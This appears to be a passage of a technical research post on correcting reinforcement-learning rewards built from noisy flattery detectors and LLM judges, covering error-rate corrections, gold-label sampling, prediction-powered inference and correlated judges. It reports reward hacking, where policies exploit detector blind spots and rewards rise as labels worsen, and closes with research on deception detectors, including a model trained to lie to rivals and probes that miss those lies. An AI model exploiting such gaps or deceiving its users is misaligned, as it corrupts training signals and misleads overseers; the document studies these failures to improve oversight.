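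| Model trained | Estimated J of the reward model | Accuracy without correction | Accuracy with correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.46 | 72.6% | 74.9% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.59 | 70.9% | 73.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.46 | 64.0% | 68.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.59 | 52.5% | 59.2% |

Since these runs used the same two error rates for every prompt, the correction multiplied every advantage by 1/J, which is equivalent to weakening the KL penalty and raising the learning rate. The gains are therefore evidence that the uncorrected runs optimised too weakly, and a developer might have achieved the same gains without any gold labels by tuning those two settings.

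Standard GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, so the division by J cancels if the flag is the whole reward. El Mansouri and colleagues solve this by dividing by an estimate of the true reward's standard deviation instead. With one reward model, accuracy was 76.5% without correction, 72.8% with the corrected reward alone and 79.1% with both the corrected reward and the new divisor. By their own formula, the first two runs should be identical, so the 3.7-point gap between them is probably run-to-run variation, although they interpret it as a sign that both changes are necessary. The gap is larger than some of the gains in the table.

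Cai, Wang and Liu (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Yet Noisy Rewards Under Imperfect Verifiers*, derive two corrections. The "backward" correction, the formula above, needs both error rates. The "forward" correction needs only the rate at which the checker rejects right answers, which for a flattery detector is the false positive rate (FPR). According to Gupta and Joshi, a developer can estimate this rate during training by having a small model recheck about 10% of the rejected answers. When the checker wrongly rejected answers in certain formats, the forward correction raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2. With real checkers, the gains were 1.2 to 2.8 points.

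The forward correction did much worse in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026). Zhu and Kang replaced half the reference answers in a mathematics dataset with a model's wrong answers and gave the correction the true error rates. Neither the forward correction nor four other improved algorithms consistently beat ordinary GRPO, and all five remained 3.1 to 7.3 points behind training on clean data. On a database task with natural annotation errors, the forward correction left models 5.1 to 16.3 points behind.

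The errors in this study were tied to particular questions. If the reference answer is wrong, the checker rejects every right answer and rewards a wrong one the model is likely to give, so J is negative for that question. A correction based on average rates doesn't reverse the update for that question. Something similar could happen with flattery. A judge that overrates a user's business plan would accept all praise for it, so J would be close to zero for that prompt, however accurate the judge is on others.

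### Measuring the error rates

El Mansouri and colleagues prove how many gold labels are enough to estimate J. To be within a fraction δ of the true value with probability 1 − η, the developer needs at most

2/(δ²J²) × log(4/η)

examples with the trait and as many without it. For J = 0.70, δ = 0.1 and η = 0.05, that is about 1,800 of each. This guarantee is cautious. By the usual normal approximation, about 200 of each would be enough for the example classifier.

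If 5% of replies are flattering, the developer has to read about 4,000 random replies to find just 200 flattering ones. El Mansouri and colleagues avoided a similar search by taking correct answers and inserting errors into half of them. A developer could similarly instruct a model to flatter, but spectrum bias would probably make the estimated TPR too high.

The random sample has to include unflagged replies, since all the misses are among them. Leaving them out would cause the verification bias described earlier.

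Even if the sample contains no misses, the true miss rate could be above zero. If that rate is m and the developer gold-checks n flattering replies, the chance of seeing no misses is (1 − m)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when m is about 3/n. Zero misses among 30 flattering replies therefore rules out, at 95% confidence, only miss rates above about 10%. To lower that limit to 3%, the developer needs 100 flattering replies, which means reading about 2,000 random replies if 5% of them are flattering, or 10,000 if 1% are.

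Zhu and Kang used this rule to check a language-model judge. They read 100 of its verdicts, added any error patterns they found to its instructions, and drew a new sample. They needed a new sample because the instructions already covered the errors in the old one. The final sample contained no errors, which puts an upper bound of about 3% on the error rate.

Passing this check doesn't rule out exploitable errors, because a detector could miss a rare style of flattery every time and still pass.

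The developer also has to repeat the measurement as the policy changes. Gupta and Joshi point out that almost all published error rates come from a fixed set of outputs, and they recommend measuring them on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training. In one run they describe, which used the model's majority answer as the label, the reward kept rising although the labels behind it were getting worse. Over roughly 260 steps, their accuracy dropped from about 0.80 to 0.48.

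An outdated correction may still be better than none. Suppose the developer divides by a J of 0.70, but training has lowered the true J to 0.40. The average penalty falls from 2 to 1.14. With the earlier settings (b = 1, β = 0.5 and a reference rate of 20%), flattery settles at 16%. It would have settled at 3% if J had stayed at 0.70, and at 27% without any correction.

### Calibrating a score with gold labels

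A developer can also use gold labels for regression calibration, which doesn't require estimating error rates. The developer fits a model that predicts the gold label from the score, then replaces each score with the model's prediction. This removes attenuation when flattery is the supposed cause in a regression.

When flattery is a confounder, calibrating the score alone doesn't help. Pearl explains that no variable computed only from the noisy measure can take the confounder's place. In the example where a confident tone is worthless, with a correlation of 0.5 and a score reliability of 0.70, the calibrated score is just 0.70 times the original, so tone still gets a credit of 0.18.

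The calibration must also use tone. The best prediction of flattery is then 0.64 × score + 0.18 × tone. If the developer regresses approval on this prediction and on tone, the prediction gets a coefficient of 1 and tone correctly gets zero.

Alternatively, the developer can put the reliability straight into a formula of Pearl's:

credit for tone = (a − bc/ρ) / (1 − dc/ρ).

Here, a is the slope of approval on tone (0.50 in the example), b is the slope of approval on the score (0.70), c is the slope of the score on tone (0.50), d is the slope of tone on the score (0.35), and ρ is the reliability (0.70). These values give a credit of zero.

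Pearl prefers to work with the chance of a score given the truth, such as the TPR, because it is more likely to stay the same in a new setting than the chance of the truth given a score. Calibration relies on the latter, so the old calibration understated the drop in flattery in the earlier example.

### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced a method in 2023 that makes no assumptions about the detector's accuracy. Their paper, *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), shows how to get valid confidence intervals from a small gold-labelled sample and a large set of predictions. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives the formula for an average, which for flattery becomes

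estimated rate = λ × average flag on the unlabelled replies + average of (gold label − λ × flag) on the labelled ones.

The second term measures the error in the flags and corrects for it. The number λ sets how much the estimate relies on the flags. The estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, and a good choice of λ makes it at least as precise as an estimate from the gold labels alone.

The table uses the earlier classifier, with a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 5%, in a hypothetical case where it flags 6% of the trained model's replies.

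| | Classifier still works | TPR has fallen to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| True rate of flattery | 1.3% | 20% |
| Rogan–Gladen estimate with old error rates | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| Prediction-powered estimate, on average | 1.3% | 20% |
| Gold labels saved by using the flags | 13% | under 1% |

The method gets the right answer even when the classifier has failed, as long as the developer draws the labelled replies at random from the current model's output. With many unlabelled replies and the best λ, the share of labels saved equals the reliability of the flags. The saving is small for rare traits because their flags have low reliability.

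With 1,000 gold labels, the 95% interval in the first column runs from about 0.7% to 2.0%. Using the gold labels alone, it would run from 0.6% to 2.0%. The Rogan–Gladen interval, which also used 1,000 gold labels, ran from just below zero to 3.4%. For a rare trait, a developer learns more by gold-checking a random sample of the trained model's replies than by using the same labels to measure error rates. (These are illustrative calculations.)

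Better judges would save more labels, but the savings may be limited. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that if a judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no correction of this kind can reduce the number of gold labels needed by more than half.

The same idea can correct the reward. Experts check a random share f of the training replies, and the developer adds (gold label − flag)/f to the flag for each checked reply. The average penalty is then right for every style of flattery, including styles that the detector misses. But if f is 5%, a missed reply that experts check gets 20 times the usual penalty, which makes training very noisy.

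Replacing the flag with the gold label on the checked replies is less noisy but needs many more checks. For mild flattery, with a J of 0.10, experts would have to check more than 44% of replies to raise J above the threshold of 0.5. Gupta and Joshi describe a similar experiment by Egashira and colleagues. With a perfect checker on every tenth step, training that would have plateaued was only delayed, but preventing collapse took a perfect checker on every second step. Even then, the model kept producing the feature that triggered the false reward.

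### Several measures of one trait

With two detectors, a developer may be able to correct for a confounder without any gold labels. Suppose W and V are two flattery scores with independent errors. Whatever they have in common must come from flattery, so their covariance reveals how much of each score is real. Pearl derives the effect of tone from this:

credit for tone = [cov(tone, approval) × cov(W, V) − cov(W, approval) × cov(tone, V)] / [var(tone) × cov(W, V) − cov(tone, W) × cov(tone, V)].

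The formula here follows from Pearl's equations. The printed formula swaps cov(W, V) and cov(tone, V). In the tone example, the numerator is 0.5 × 1 − 1 × 0.5 = 0, which is correct.

According to Pearl, later work with Kuroki relaxes some of the conditions. In linear models, the effect can be recovered even if tone and one of the scores directly influence each other, as do approval and the other score. For categorical traits, the error rates can be worked out from the data alone under certain conditions.

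A similar method works for a yes-or-no trait with three judges. Their verdicts on a reply can form eight patterns, whose frequencies provide seven independent numbers. If the judges' errors are independent, there are also seven unknowns: the rate of flattery and a TPR and FPR for each judge. The developer can therefore solve for all of them, but has no numbers left to test whether the errors are independent.

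Kohli's results suggest that they often aren't. Nine language models from seven families, released in 2024 and 2025, judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The gold label for each of the 1,000 items was the majority verdict of 100 people. Kohli converted the correlation between the judges' errors into a number of effective votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation),

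where k is the number of judges. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 2.18 independent votes. At the same correlation, no number of judges would be worth more than about 2.6.

The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge and about 94% for a simulated panel with independent errors. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, but independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Even when the judges were unanimous, they were right only 90.9% of the time.

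Better ways of combining the votes barely helped. Inferring each judge's error rates from the pattern of agreement, or giving more weight to accurate judges, closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting, even with access to the gold labels. Results were similar on two other datasets of this kind and on a test of which of two responses is better, where the nine judges were worth 2.0 votes. Gupta and Joshi mention another method that models the causes of shared errors. It beat majority voting on most benchmarks, but nobody has tested it in reinforcement learning.

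Kohli didn't study flattery, but we can apply the same correlation to Pearl's formula. If two flattery scores each have a reliability of 0.70 and their errors have a correlation of 0.39, the formula overestimates their reliability as 0.82. Tone then gets a credit of 0.09, so the correction removes half of the false credit that remained after adjusting for one score.

Judges' errors can be correlated because some flattery is subtle, which makes all judges more likely to miss it. In Kohli's main analysis, this shared difficulty explained only 6.8% of the gap to independent voting. But any correlation between judges that flattery itself doesn't explain violates the assumption behind Pearl's formula, whatever the cause. Training can also increase the correlation, because replies that get past one judge may get past the others too.

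### When the error rates are unknown

A developer who doesn't know the error rates can still work out which results are possible. Pearl suggests assuming a range or a probability distribution for the rates and calculating the result for each possible value. For example, a classifier might flag 6% of replies as flattering. If its TPR is between 50% and 90% and its FPR is between 3% and 5%, then between 1.2% and 6.4% of replies are actually flattering.

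Partial checks narrow the range. In the earlier example where people checked every flagged reply, flagged flattery made up 2% of all replies. The true rate is 2% divided by the TPR, which is between 2.2% and 4%. The FPR no longer matters, but the upper limit of 4% still depends on the assumption that the TPR is at least 50%.

The same approach works for confounding. Applying Pearl's formula to the tone example with different assumed reliabilities gives:

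| Assumed reliability of the flattery score | Credit for tone |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.18 |
| 0.8 | 0.08 |
| 0.7 | 0 |
| 0.6 | −0.12 |
| 0.5 | −0.31 |

A developer who knows only that the reliability is between 0.6 and 0.8 can't tell whether users like a confident tone, dislike it or don't care, so they shouldn't reward or penalise it on this evidence.

Simulation-extrapolation is useful when the developer knows the size of the random error but has no convenient formula for its effect. The developer adds more random error to the measurement, sees how the result changes, and extrapolates back to zero error. In the tone example, adjusting for the original score gives tone a credit of 0.18. Adding random error equal to the original amount raises the credit to 0.27, and adding twice the original amount raises it to 0.32. A quadratic curve through these three points gives 0.06 at zero error. The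 correct credit is zero, so the method removes two-thirds of the false credit, and a better choice of curve would remove all of it.

A developer could apply this to training by flipping extra flags at random in some runs. The code-generation results from *Rate or Fate?* allow a rough test. The models solved 18.6% of problems at J = 0.7 and 15.3% on average at J = 0.3. A straight line through these points predicts 21.1% for a perfect checker, and the measured result was 20.8%. But the errors in those experiments were random. Adding random flips to a detector with exploitable errors wouldn't show what would happen without the exploitable ones. (The calculations in this subsection are illustrative.)

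Some bounds hold whichever labels are wrong, as long as the number of wrong labels is limited. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) considers an adversary who can reverse a limited number of preference labels. It trims the training objective to reduce the damage and proves a limit on how far the resulting policy can be from one trained on clean labels. Since the proofs cover the worst case, they also cover systematic errors. But they assume a fixed set of labels and log-linear models, which are much simpler than language models.

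### Why gold labels for deception are disputed

Every correction that uses gold labels recovers whatever those labels measure. Careful readers can label flattery by comparing the praise with the work. Deception is harder to label because the correct label may depend on what the model believes and intends.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers don't yet have the labelled examples they need to evaluate such detectors. They are concerned with strategic deception, in which a model systematically tries to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. They exclude sycophancy, which developers can measure from behaviour and probably reduce with ordinary training. They describe three problems:

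- The behaviour may be a reflex. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to users named Alice has probably learned a response to the name, and may not be trying to make Alice believe anything.
- The model may be playing a role. Many tests put it in a fictional scenario that encourages deception, and it may treat this as an instruction to act.
- The prompt may change what the model believes. An answer that contradicts its statements elsewhere could then be honest.

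Smith and colleagues suggest telling a reflex from a strategy by changing the scenario and checking whether the behaviour changes with the model's beliefs. They also consider workarounds, such as labelling false statements regardless of intent, or using the model's written reasoning to decide whether it meant to deceive. They think these are valuable but insufficient. For example, labels based on written reasoning are sound for current models but may not be for future ones.

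Collecting more labels doesn't settle a dispute about definitions. Suppose that 150 of 200 transcripts labelled deceptive are role-play, and that a detector catches 95% of these but only 30% of the strategic cases. Its measured TPR is 79%. If a trained model deceives strategically in 10% of its replies and never role-plays, a detector with an FPR of 5% flags 7.5% of replies. The correction for error rates then gives an estimate of 3.4%. (This is an illustrative calculation.)

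Even when labels are certainly correct, it can be unclear what a detector has learned. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) studied a game in which a model has a secret value, 0 or 1, and should report the true value to an ally and the opposite value to a rival. Jayabahu trained linear probes to read the true value from the model's activations.

If the training examples contain only allies, the true value is always the same as the answer the game prescribes, so the labels can't determine which of the two the probe learns. With rivals, the prescribed answer is the opposite of the true value, so a probe that tracks the prescribed answer predicts the opposite of the true value.

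This happened with a Gemma-2-9B model that learned through reinforcement learning to lie to every rival in the test. A probe trained on conversations with allies had an AUC of 0.006 for the true value in conversations with rivals. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation had an AUC of 1.000 on the same activations, so they still contained the information. The second probe also had about twice as many training examples, and it may have been reading a copy of the value from the prompt.

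A low error rate on conversations with allies didn't show whether a probe would work on conversations with rivals. For one prompt given to Llama-3.1-8B, two probes were 100% accurate on new conversations with allies, but with rivals, one had an AUC of 0.986 and the other 0.080. If a lie detector compared the second probe's reading with the model's answer, the two would tend to agree when the model lied, and the detector would miss the lies.

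The remedy is to include labelled examples for which the possible explanations predict different results. For deception, that means cases where the model's prescribed answer is false. Similarly, if every flattering reply in the gold-labelled sample is warm and every plain one is cold, even perfect labels can't show whether a flattery detector has learned flattery or warmth.
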